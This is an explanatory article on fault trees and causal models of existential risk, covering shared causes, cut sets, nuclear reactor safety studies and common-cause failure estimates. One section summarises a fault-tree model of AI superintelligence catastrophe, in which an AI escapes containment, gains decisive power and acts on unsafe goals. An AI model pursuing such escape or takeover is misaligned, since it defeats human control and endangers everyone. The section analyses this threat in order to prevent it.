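# Shared causes and correlated failure in models of existential risk

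## Causal models of existential risk and the factors their pathways share

A causal model of existential risk describes how humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its future potential. It breaks each pathway into steps, links causes to effects with arrows, and often assigns a probability to each link. Researchers use these models to work out what would have to go wrong before a disaster became irreversible, and where someone could intervene.

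Different pathways to existential catastrophe can share causes. A war between great powers could lead to a nuclear exchange, but it could also push states to develop biological weapons and wreck the cooperation that pandemic control depends on. An analyst who treats nuclear war and pandemics as unrelated will miss what the conflict contributes to both, and may get the total risk wrong. If the probability of each failure stays the same, a shared cause makes it more likely that both happen and therefore less likely that at least one does. An analyst who ignores the shared cause would then underestimate the risk if catastrophe requires both failures, and overestimate it if one is enough.

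An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe is severe worldwide harm from which recovery may still be possible. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster risk office and the International Science Council, gives a threshold for global catastrophe of at least 10%, and up to 25%, of the world's population. It also notes that the field has no single agreed definition of either term.

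"Potential" is hard to define. Greaves (2023) surveys possible definitions of existential catastrophe in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and asks, among other things, whether the definition should depend on what actually follows an event or on the prospects that remain just after it. If a plague left a few thousand survivors with a slim chance of rebuilding, and they did rebuild, the plague would be an existential catastrophe under the second definition but not the first. The choice of definition therefore determines the endpoint of a causal model.

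### Nodes, arrows and probabilities

In 2020 Michael Aird published a set of causal diagrams for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk. One of his examples takes the bare claim that bioengineering could lead to extinction and fills in the steps:

risky research → dangerous pathogen → pandemic → collapse of civilization → extinction

Each item in the chain is a node, meaning an event, condition or variable. Each arrow stands for a causal influence, and the whole chain is a pathway. Aird uses "collapse" to mean a drastic and lasting fall in population, or in political, economic and social complexity, across essentially the entire world.

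An arrow means that one event can lead to the next, not that it must. A new pathogen may never leave the laboratory, and a society that collapses may recover. Each arrow therefore needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose that five of every 100 releases of a dangerous new pathogen would grow into pandemics. The probability of a pandemic given a release, written P(pandemic | release), is then 0.05. This number does not measure how often releases happen, or how likely it is that a release came first when a pandemic is under way.

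Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), reduce every such pathway to three steps, with a layer of defense at each. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They calculate the probability of extinction from a given risk by multiplying the probability that it gets past prevention, the probability that it gets past response given that prevention has failed, and the probability that it gets past resilience given that both have failed. The last probability therefore depends on how resilient the world is after prevention and response have failed, and such a world may well be badly governed.

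Pathways can also skip steps. A laboratory accident can start a pandemic before anyone has shared the research or meant to use it. Military scientists might deliberately release a pathogen they developed themselves, which limits on publication would not prevent. Some disasters could kill everyone without a distinct period of collapse, so seed banks, which exist to help survivors restart farming, would be useless. Aird draws each skipped step as an extra arrow and warns that ignoring these arrows could badly distort both estimates and the choice of remedies.

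Now add a pathway through nuclear war, and let one factor feed both:

great-power conflict → nuclear war → collapse of civilization → extinction

great-power conflict → risky research

The last arrow is included because states that expect to fight each other have a reason to fund weapons research, including research on pathogens. With this arrow, great-power conflict becomes a shared node, one that lies on or influences more than one pathway. Collapse is also a shared node, since both pathways run through it. Less conflict would make both disasters less likely to begin. Refuges and food stores would help only at the collapse stage, where they could support survivors of either disaster but not prevent it.

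Aird states that risks from new technology, other human actions or nature can look very different at first and need different kinds of prevention, but once the harm begins, they often resemble each other and respond to the same measures. The arrow from conflict to research extends his diagrams, which he did not design to capture interactions between risks. He also did not design them to capture feedback, such as how a smaller catastrophe might make later researchers more cautious.

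More arrows also make a diagram harder to read. A reader of Aird's post replied that he had drawn a causal map of all global risks and found it too tangled to follow, and he recommended maps of fewer than ten elements. The field has still moved toward more complex models. Sundaram and Mani, drawing on a history by Beard and Torres, describe early work that traced simple chains, such as nuclear conflict leading to firestorms, then soot in the stratosphere, then famine. More recent work treats catastrophe as a feature of complex, highly networked systems.

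### Three ways for failures to coincide

If a country's records showed that food shortages and epidemics tend to occur in the same years, at least three causal explanations would fit.

A war may cause both a food shortage and an epidemic, because armies burn crops and fighting closes clinics. In a causal diagram of this case, an arrow runs from the war to each of them, and no arrow runs between them. The war is their common cause, and engineers call the result common-cause failure.

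Or the shortage may cause the epidemic, as hungry people leave their villages and crowd into camps where disease spreads. This is a cascade, in which one failure causes another, and it can happen without a war.

In the remaining story, the two disasters share a weakness. The country has no grain reserve and few doctors because its government has neglected both for decades. A drought then becomes a shortage and an imported virus becomes an epidemic, though a better-prepared country would have contained both. The neglect makes each shock more likely to become a disaster, but it causes neither shock. The Cascade Institute (2025), a research center that studies interacting global crises, bases its model of crises on this distinction between weakness and shock. Slow-moving stresses erode a system's resilience, and a fast-moving trigger then tips it into crisis. The institute considers the time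 and place of triggers largely unpredictable, but researchers can track stresses because they develop over longer periods and wider areas. One stress may also affect several global systems.

Correlation cannot distinguish between these three explanations, because all of them can produce the same records. Timing is not enough either. If epidemics regularly follow shortages, hunger may be spreading disease, or war may be ruining harvests faster than it ruins clinics. A shared weakness can even produce no correlation. If the neglect stays constant throughout the period, and droughts and viruses arrive independently, shortages and epidemics will be uncorrelated even though the neglect makes both more frequent.

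Better evidence that one thing causes another comes from changing the first and watching the second. Suppose relief agencies ship in food after a failed harvest and do nothing else. If epidemics become rarer, hunger was helping to cause them. If epidemics continue as before, the two probably occur together for some other reason. Nobody can run that test on human extinction, and there are no past cases to study, so a modeler has to argue from known mechanisms and smaller disasters.

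The remedies differ in each case. Food aid does little against an epidemic caused by war; the country needs peace, or at least clinics and grain stores that the fighting cannot reach. In a cascade, relieving the shortage with food aid also helps prevent the epidemic. Clean water in the camps can break the link between the two, stopping the epidemic even though people still go hungry. If the problem is a shared weakness, the country has to build up what it lacks, such as doctors and grain reserves. This takes longer but also helps against shocks that nobody has foreseen.

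Real events often combine these structures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision on Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert to the island. The resulting congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and takeoff, and two of them collided on the runway. The attack had set off a chain of events that removed a safeguard at Tenerife. A global catastrophe could likewise remove some of humanity's defenses, so that a second catastrophe soon afterward caused extinction when neither would have done so alone.

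Such combinations may add little to the total risk. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord was skeptical of arguments from "double catastrophes". Two rare and independent events hardly ever coincide, so such an argument must show either that the two are really correlated or that the first makes the second far more likely. Ord said he had found it hard to get large numbers from such arguments, though he added that few people had tried.

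The tools for analyzing these structures come from several fields. Engineers devised fault trees for missile systems in the early 1960s and later used them to estimate the chance of nuclear reactor accidents, where a single fire or flood could disable several backup systems at once. Decision analysts drew diagrams of uncertain choices and their consequences. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed Bayesian networks, which attach conditional probabilities to graphs much like the ones above. Network scientists and financial economists studied cascades, such as blackouts that spread across power grids and defaults that spread from bank to bank.

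### Hazards and risk factors

A hazard is a source of harm, such as an asteroid or a virus. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe, often through several pathways. The EA Forum entry *Existential risk factor* pairs it with the "security factor", which lowers that probability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues stress that a risk factor need not be able to cause extinction directly. A regional war, for example, may hinder the global cooperation that many defenses rely on, even if it never spreads. Some factors involve no striking event. As economies grow more specialized and interdependent, humanity may gradually become less able to recover from a disaster. Ord measures a factor by how far total existential risk would fall without it.

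Disaster research has a related vocabulary. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared in 2018, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) write existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, such as a missing institution or public distrust of the authorities. Exposure is the extent of contact between the hazard and the vulnerability. For example, if a volcanic eruption dims the sun for several years, the eruption is the hazard, reliance on each year's harvest is a vulnerability, and exposure depends on how much of the world's farmland lies under the darkened sky. Vulnerability and exposure have no agreed units, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation, but it does show that a hazard poses no risk if no vulnerability is exposed to it.

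Liu and colleagues therefore argue that a focus on hazards is too narrow. Blocking one route to catastrophe may barely lower its overall probability if other routes remain open. A simple technical fix can also do harm by giving governments an excuse to avoid harder reforms.

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post, uses probability theory to question whether risks and risk factors differ in any important way. Let X be an existential risk and Y a factor that makes it more likely, so that P(X | Y) > P(X). Then P(Y | X) > P(Y), because both inequalities mean that X and Y occur together more often than they would if they were independent. For example, if war makes a devastating pandemic more probable, then learning of a devastating pandemic makes war more probable too. These probabilities alone therefore don't distinguish the risk from the factor.

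The algebra is correct. According to a reply to the post, the difficulty lies in defining causation and has little to do with existential risk. Newton's equation relating force to acceleration has no direction either, yet a person who pushes a sofa causes it to move. The reply follows Pearl in basing causation on the difference between what someone manipulates and what changes as a result. For example, people store food when war looks close, so full cupboards and war predict each other. Settling the dispute would remove the reason to store food, but emptying the cupboards would not prevent the war.

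The post also argues, more convincingly, that the same thing can be both a risk and a factor. Climate change might leave the Earth unable to support complex societies, or it might only make humanity more vulnerable to other threats. If a pandemic killed much of humanity and a war then caused the permanent collapse of civilization, the war would seem to be the existential risk simply because it came last. The reply largely accepts this and says the labels depend on which problem someone is working on. A specialist in biological threats will treat great-power conflict as an external factor, while someone trying to prevent nuclear war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism as one. A causal diagram can show climate change in both roles, with one path leading straight to catastrophe and another passing through a pandemic.

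## Fault trees in which one event appears on several branches

When one factor lies on two paths to the same catastrophe, an analyst estimating the catastrophe's probability has to treat it as a single factor. Engineers do this with fault trees, diagrams that trace a stated failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The failure is called the top event, and gates connect it to its causes. An AND gate means everything beneath it must happen, while an OR gate means any one thing beneath it is enough. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

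### Building the tree

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a small practice system in which one component sends a signal to two others. Either of these can pass it to a fourth, which passes it to the output. The components could be electronic modules, valves in a pipe or people in a chain of command. For example, a director might give an order to two managers, either of whom can relay it to a supervisor, who relays it to the crew. The top event is then "the crew receives no order".

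The analyst looks for the immediate cause and moves down one step at a time. The crew receives no order because the supervisor sends none. Either the supervisor got the order and failed to relay it, or the supervisor never got it, so these two causes join at an OR gate. An analyst who jumped straight to "the supervisor never got it" would miss the supervisor's own lapse. The supervisor gets nothing only if both managers send nothing, so their failures join at an AND gate. Each manager sends nothing because of a personal lapse or because the director gave no order, so there is an OR gate under each manager.

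The director's silence now appears twice, once under each manager. The analyst could ask why the director was silent, but has to stop somewhere, and Vesely and colleagues recommend stopping at failures for which data exist. They also tell analysts to define every input to a gate before developing any of them further. If a component would spread a fault by working normally, they tell analysts to assume that it does work normally, rather than count on a lucky breakdown to stop the fault.

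### Minimal cut sets

Every fault tree is equivalent to an equation in Boolean algebra, where each event either happens or does not. Let + stand for OR and · for AND. Let D be the director's silence, M₁ and M₂ the managers' own lapses, and V the supervisor's lapse. Then

T = V + (M₁ + D) · (M₂ + D)

and multiplying out the brackets gives

T = V + M₁·M₂ + M₁·D + D·M₂ + D·D

Two rules shorten this. D·D equals D, because "the director is silent and the director is silent" describes a single event. D + M₁·D also equals D, because whenever the director and a manager both fail, the director has failed. What remains is

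T = V + D + M₁·M₂

Each term is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. The crew gets no order if the supervisor fails, if the director fails, or if both managers do. Having two managers protects against a lapse by one of them, but not against a silent director. This is easy to miss in the original tree, where the director appears only beneath an AND gate.

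An analyst can apply the rule D·D = D only after recognizing that both entries are the same event. An analyst who wrote D₁ under one manager and D₂ under the other could not simplify D₁·D₂, and would treat a single failure as two that must both occur. Suppose that D, M₁ and M₂ are independent and each has a probability of 0.1. The probability that neither manager relays an order is then 0.109, which is 0.1 for the director failing plus 0.9 × 0.01 for both managers failing when the director does not. If the analyst treated D₁ and D₂ as independent events, each manager's branch would fail with probability 0.19, and both would fail with probability 0.0361, about a third of the correct figure.

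### The probability of the top event

A repeated event can also make a catastrophe less likely than independent copies would suggest. Consider the tree

T = (S AND A) OR (S AND B) OR C

Let S be a great-power war. A means that restraints on nuclear escalation would fail in such a war, and B means that restraints on biological weapons would. C is an unrelated disaster. Assume all four events are independent, with P(S) = 0.2, P(A) = P(B) = 0.1 and P(C) = 0.01. These numbers simplify the arithmetic and are not estimates of real risks.

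The minimal cut sets are {S, A}, {S, B} and {C}. Since S appears in two of them, the analyst can factor it out and write T = S·(A + B) + C. The calculation then takes three steps:

- P(A or B) = 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19
- P(S and (A or B)) = 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038
- P(T) = 0.038 + 0.01 − 0.00038 ≈ 0.0476

If the analyst treats S as two independent events, each war pathway still has a probability of 0.02, but the probability that at least one occurs rises from 0.038 to 0.0396. Adding C gives a total of 0.0492, which is slightly too high.

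A war that feeds both the nuclear and biological pathways concentrates the same number of disasters in fewer possible worlds than two independent wars would. If each pathway occurs in 200 of 10,000 worlds and one war feeds both, the two coincide in 20 worlds, so at least one occurs in 380. With two independent wars, they would coincide in only four worlds, and at least one would occur in 396.

The analyst underestimates the risk instead if humanity could survive either disaster but not both. The top event is then (S·A)·(S·B), which reduces to S·A·B and has a probability of 0.002. Treating the two appearances of S as independent would give 0.0004, which is too low by a factor of 1/P(S), or five. This factor grows as the shared event becomes rarer. If the war had a probability of 0.01, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 100.

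A common shortcut is to add up the probabilities of the cut sets, which in the original example gives 0.05. According to Vesely and colleagues, this "rare event approximation" is accurate to within about 10% when each probability is below 0.1, and any error is an overestimate. A repeated event therefore causes little error in the total if the analyst has found the right cut sets and they are all improbable. The large errors arise earlier, when the analyst multiplies probabilities at an AND gate without noticing that its branches share an event.

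The same algebra also gives the smallest sets of events whose prevention would rule out the top event. In this example, preventing S and C is enough, and so is preventing A, B and C. Preventing the war therefore has the same effect on the top event as securing both kinds of weapon, though it may be much harder. Importance measures, which show how much the top event's probability depends on each event, can help in choosing between the two.

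### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers were the first to apply these methods on a large scale. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, describes a meeting in March 1972 between Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, and Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The commission wanted to know how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probability of each chain of failures among a reactor's thousands of safety components and combine the results, which persuaded Hanauer but left him uneasy.

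The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial event such as a broken pipe and work forward to the possible outcomes. Critics attacked its calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely, but found that the study had understated its uncertainty, partly because it had dealt poorly with common-cause failures.

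Their main example concerned control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction. The study estimated the probability that three particular neighboring rods would all fail. The probability of a single rod failing was about 10⁻⁴. For the lower bound, the study treated the rods as independent, which gives (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². For the upper bound, it assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod failed, all of them would, which gives 10⁻⁶. It then multiplied the two bounds and took the square root, which gives 10⁻⁹.

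Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic mean of the bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which they rounded to 10⁻⁶. The answer therefore depended mostly on the choice of average and hardly at all on knowledge of what might disable several rods together.

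Operating experience gave a better estimate for the shutdown system as a whole. Operators of a German reactor had found its shutdown system inoperable during a test. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, from which Lewis and colleagues derived a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ each time a reactor needed to shut down. This was four to five times the study's estimate, a much smaller discrepancy than one might expect from the dispute over three rods.

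The group also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total risk. But the study made its estimates too pessimistic by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

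The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power industry, had published its own reviews in 1975. Its reply to Lewis, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, agreed with the group on most issues. It disagreed about accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down, and about whether the study's estimates were too low. EPRI judged them most likely too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. In a later summary, it added that Lewis had found little new. The reply addresses whether the estimates were too high or too low, which Lewis's group had left open. It does less to answer the group's main complaint, that the error bounds were too narrow, because that can be true even if the estimates are too pessimistic.

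The NRC accepted the Lewis findings and told its staff to use the methods with caution. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the agency's blog, quotes a former senior official who recalled a "chilling effect". In March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant that its operators misunderstood. The 1975 study had named small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Interest in the methods then revived. Vesely and colleagues wrote their handbook partly in response to the Lewis group's recommendation. NASA had given up such calculations after one produced an unacceptably low chance of mission success. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*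 (2002), it returned to them only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Fault trees for superintelligence and nuclear war

The reactor study had some data on valves, pumps and control rods. Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) presents a fault tree for an event with no such data. In their model, ASI-PATH, an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans in all respects, then gains enough power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

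Six conditions must all hold for this to happen:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build a "seed" AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails, so that the AI gains decisive power.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

The conditions on goals and deterrence depend on the choice of top event. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe. Someone who regards a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe could drop those conditions, which would shorten the tree and raise the probability of the top event.

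Since all six conditions must hold, a cause that promotes several of them makes the top event, the catastrophe, more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. If each condition had a probability of 0.5 and they were independent, the top event's probability would be 1/64, or about 0.016. If a single factor made all six hold or fail together, it would be 0.5.

ASI-PATH includes possible interventions that could have such an effect. One is a system of review boards that would assess risky AI projects and stop or redirect them. Barrett and Baum draw arrows from the boards to each route by which someone might build a seed AI, such as a program with human-level general intelligence, a program that specializes in writing AI code, or a digital copy of a human brain. Another arrow runs to the event in which developers create a superintelligence without any containment. The arrows are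 separate because the boards may affect some of these events more than others. They might work well against designs partly modeled on the brain, which could need large dedicated projects, but poorly against an AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

The boards therefore affect two of the six conditions. If they overlooked a secret project, which Barrett and Baum consider a real possibility, nobody would stop its developers from building a seed AI or make them contain it. Boolean reduction cannot account for this dependence, because "someone builds a seed AI" and "nobody contains it" are different events that share no variable. The analyst has to calculate the tree once with effective boards and once without them, then average the results. Suppose the boards are as likely to be effective as not, and each failure has a probability of 0.2 with effective boards and 0.6 without. Each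 failure then has a marginal probability of 0.4, and multiplying the two gives 0.16. The correct probability that both occur is the average of 0.04 and 0.36, which is 0.20. Bayesian networks organize this kind of calculation by giving each variable a table of conditional probabilities.

The part of Barrett and Baum's model about safe goals uses repeated modules. It distinguishes three approaches: proving mathematically that the goals are safe, training the AI toward safe goals as it improves, and anything else. Each approach has the same module, X, beneath it, which lists five ways to fail. Developers may make no attempt, work from a flawed theory, implement a sound theory badly, suffer interference from an adversary, or fail in some other way. Each of these has another module, Y, beneath it, which separates failure before the AI's rapid self-improvement from failure during it. This part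 of the model therefore has 30 bottom nodes (3 approaches × 5 ways to fail × 2 periods).

A second intervention, "encourage safety", represents promoting research on AI safety and acts on all 30. Its strength may also vary. Persuading developers to attempt a proof before they launch a system may be fairly easy, but once self-improvement is under way there may be no time to correct a faulty theory.

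Reusing a module is different from repeating an event. In the war example, S is one event that appears twice. In ASI-PATH, a flawed theory behind a proof and a flawed theory behind a training method are two events, and the analyst is right to label them separately. But a single philosophical mistake about which goals are safe could cause both. If one successful approach is enough to make the AI safe, its goals will be unsafe only if every approach fails. In that case, an analyst who treated the modules as independent would underestimate the risk of unsafe goals.

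Barrett and Baum are also unsure about some of the gates. Building safe goals into the seed AI might be enough, as might training it well later, or both might be necessary. If either measure is enough, the safeguard fails only when both fail, which calls for an AND gate. If both are necessary, the safeguard fails when either one fails, which calls for an OR gate. Barrett and Baum label such gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version a probability. As in the war example, the gate determines whether a shared cause raises or lowers the risk.

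ASI-PATH assigns no probabilities. Barrett and Baum considered many of the values too uncertain and left estimating them to later research. The model can therefore show where safeguards might depend on the same thing, but not how strongly they do.

Fault trees were used to study existential risk before ASI-PATH. One earlier example that Barrett and Baum cite is their own 2013 analysis, with K. R. Hostetler, of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. A simple version of that danger has the same form as the war example above. Let S be a political crisis, A the event that American leaders would mistake a false alarm for an attack during a crisis, and B the same event for Russian leaders. The crisis belongs on both branches because it would make each side more likely to believe an alarm. One mistaken launch is enough to start a war, so an analyst who treated the crisis as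 two independent events would slightly overestimate the risk. The tree should not include a Russian launch in response to real American missiles as another independent mistake. That sequence is a cascade, because the first launch would have caused the second.

### Causes after a failure

Minimal cut sets describe how a system could fail. After an accident, investigators also want to know which events actually caused it, and the answer can depend on how they draw the tree. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studies this problem using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definitions of causation. Under these definitions, an event is a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other facts held fixed or altered.

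One example is a canal lock in Utrecht with an underwater camera. When members of the public see a fish waiting on the video feed, they can ring an online doorbell so that the operator opens the lock. The operator can also watch the feed. The lock stays closed if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator miss the fish. If the electricity fails and the public misses the fish while the operator is watching, the power failure explains the closed lock, and the public's lapse seems irrelevant.

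An analyst could also draw the tree with the power failure on two branches:

(electricity fails OR public fails) AND (electricity fails OR operator fails)

The redrawn tree has the same minimal cut sets as the original and gives the same probability. But under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, the public's lapse is a cause of the closed lock only in the redrawn tree. In the original tree, the public's lapse leads to an AND gate that also requires the operator to fail, and the operator did not fail. In the redrawn tree, every gate between the public's lapse and the top event has failed, even though the power failure alone would have been enough. Two later versions of the definition exclude the public's lapse as a cause in both trees. One of them, the "modified" definition, always gives the same answer for trees with the same logic.

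Caltais and colleagues do not regard it as a defect that causes depend on how the tree is drawn, because a gate in the middle of a tree can represent a real event, which someone might prevent directly or which might happen for a reason the analyst left out. They also prove that the drawing makes no difference to which basic events count as causes if no event feeds more than one gate, or if the tree simply lists its minimal cut sets under an OR gate. In these trees, a basic event is a cause under the original definition exactly when it belongs to a minimal cut set that has fully occurred. This equivalence can fail in other trees with shared events.

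The war example lists its cut sets in this way. If the war, the failure of nuclear restraint and the unrelated disaster all happened, each would count as a cause under the original definition. Under the modified definition, the causes would be pairs, such as the war together with the unrelated disaster, because preventing the war alone would not have saved anyone. These differences do not change the probability of the top event, but they matter for near misses and smaller disasters, where investigators who draw different but equivalent trees might blame different people.

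### What a fault tree leaves out

A standard fault tree has a fixed structure, but failures can change the system it describes. As Vesely and colleagues point out, an airplane that has lost one of its four engines is a new system with different landing characteristics. After a nuclear war, the hospitals and governments in the pandemic branch of a tree might no longer exist. The structure may also be wrong for a similar system elsewhere. The Reactor Safety Study examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. In one of the two, an automatic pump shutoff had cut the calculated probability of a core melt in one type of accident by a factor of ten, but many of the other 98 had no such shutoff.

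Basic events have only two states, which fits many hazards poorly. Lewis and colleagues give as examples a valve that leaks instead of opening or closing fully, and fires that differ in size and in how soon someone puts them out. A pandemic could likewise kill one person in a thousand or one in three. An analyst can enter several levels of severity as separate events, but the tree then grows quickly.

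A fault tree also has no loops. A false alarm could heighten a political crisis, which could make leaders more likely to believe the next alarm. To include this feedback, the analyst would have to draw the crisis and the alarms again for each stage, with new probabilities.

The hardest problem is a dependency that nobody has listed. Lewis and colleagues thought analysts could not prove that a fault tree is complete, and could only try to show that whatever they had left out was small. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this difficulty is worse for AI, because classical methods assume that analysts can specify most failures in advance, while AI systems have many uses and work in open-ended settings. ASI-PATH has catch-all nodes for other designs and other failures, but these nodes don't show what those failures might have in common with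 the rest.

Omitting a connection between two basic events from a fault tree affects the result, because the usual calculation multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. Where data are scarce, Lewis and colleagues recommended reporting a range instead of a single figure, and varying the assumptions to see how much the result changes. Engineers can also allow for shared causes they cannot identify. The beta-factor model, for example, attributes a fixed fraction of each component's failures to a cause that disables all similar components at once.

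## Safeguards that fail from the same cause

Where a failure could be disastrous, engineers usually set up several safeguards, so that each can stop an accident that has got past the others. They call this defense in depth. A nuclear plant, for example, has reliable equipment for normal operation, instruments that detect problems, and plans for emergencies. The psychologist James Reason compared such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

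Using several safeguards is attractive because, if they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together is very small. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. In a fault tree, the safeguards sit beneath an AND gate, and a cause that disables all of them is a minimal cut set by itself. Real safeguards fall between these two extremes, and the protection they give depends heavily on how correlated their failures are.

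### One weakness in three layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defense in depth against extinction: prevention, response and resilience. Their formula is correct even if the layers depend on each other, because it uses each layer's probability of failing once the earlier layers have failed. An analyst who instead uses each layer's average failure rate assumes that the layers fail independently.

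International cooperation could affect all three layers. If it broke down, governments might stop inspecting each other's laboratories, withhold early reports of an outbreak, and refuse to share food afterward. Suppose cooperation is as likely to be good as poor, and each layer fails with probability 0.1 when cooperation is good and 0.5 when it is poor. Each layer's average failure probability is 0.3, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.027. The correct probability that all three fail is the average of 0.1³ and 0.5³, which is 0.063, more than twice as high.

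The difference arises because a failure of prevention is evidence of poor cooperation. It raises the probability that cooperation is poor from 1/2 to 5/6, so response fails with probability 0.43 instead of 0.3. If response also fails, cooperation is almost certainly poor, and resilience fails with probability 0.48.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left interactions between layers out of their advice on dividing a budget, and noted that these could help as well as harm. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, but they might also hinder a group trying to spread a second disease. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn against any response that relies on what the disaster destroys, such as a plan for power cuts that is stored only on computers.

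### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model, which allows for shared causes that nobody has identified, needs only two numbers: q, the probability that a safeguard fails when needed, and β, the fraction of those failures that come from a cause disabling every safeguard of its kind. The shared cause has probability βq, and each safeguard also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)q. Two safeguards fail together if the shared cause occurs or if both fail separately:

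P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability of joint failure is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.0001. A shared cause behind one failure in ten therefore makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

| Number of safeguards | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
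| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

A third safeguard barely helps, because the probability of joint failure cannot fall below the shared part, βq = 0.001, however many similar safeguards are added. With two safeguards, halving β helps much more, lowering the probability of joint failure to 0.00059.

If a system needs both components to work, the shared cause instead reduces the risk of failure, as in the war example. The probability that at least one component fails is 0.0189 with the shared cause and 0.0199 without it.

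Components are more likely to fail from the same cause if they share a design, a maintenance crew or a room. Engineers can judge β from such similarities or estimate it from records of past failures.

### Estimates from nuclear plant records

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables everything, but contaminated fuel might stop two generators out of four. The alpha-factor model allows for this. In a group of m similar components, αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail from the same cause:

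αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of events that disabled k components. For a pair, α₂ is smaller than β because one event that disables both components counts as two component failures in β. The conversion is β = 2α₂ / (1 + α₂).

*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) explains how Idaho National Laboratory estimates these fractions for the NRC. Two analysts classify the events in failure reports from US plants, and outside experts check the results. Few events are clear-cut. One pump may have stopped while an identical one was only badly worn, or the two may have failed some time apart. The analysts therefore weight each event by how far the components had degraded, how close together in time they failed, and how likely they are to have shared a cause. Since records for any one group size are sparse,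 the analysts also convert events in larger or smaller groups into equivalents for the size they are studying.

In an example with data from 1995 to 2005, these adjustments left the equivalent of 37.9 joint failures among 2,167 failure events in pairs, so α₂ was about 1.7% and β about 3.4%. Data from 1980 to 1995 had given an α₂ of 4.7%, or a β of about 9%, close to the 0.1 used in the calculation above. Other data sets ending between 2003 and 2007 gave an α₂ of 2.6% to 4.1%.

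Shared causes often disable only part of a larger group. In the same 1995–2005 example, about 63% of the common-cause events in groups of four disabled two components, and only 18% disabled all four. A beta-factor model fitted to pairs would therefore overestimate the chance that every component in a larger group fails.

The average also hides large differences between causes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report an α₂ of 1.07% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. When the cause was environmental, such as fire or debris, the figure was 3.47%. If debris is known to have caused one pump to fail, a second pump is therefore more likely to fail too than the average suggests.

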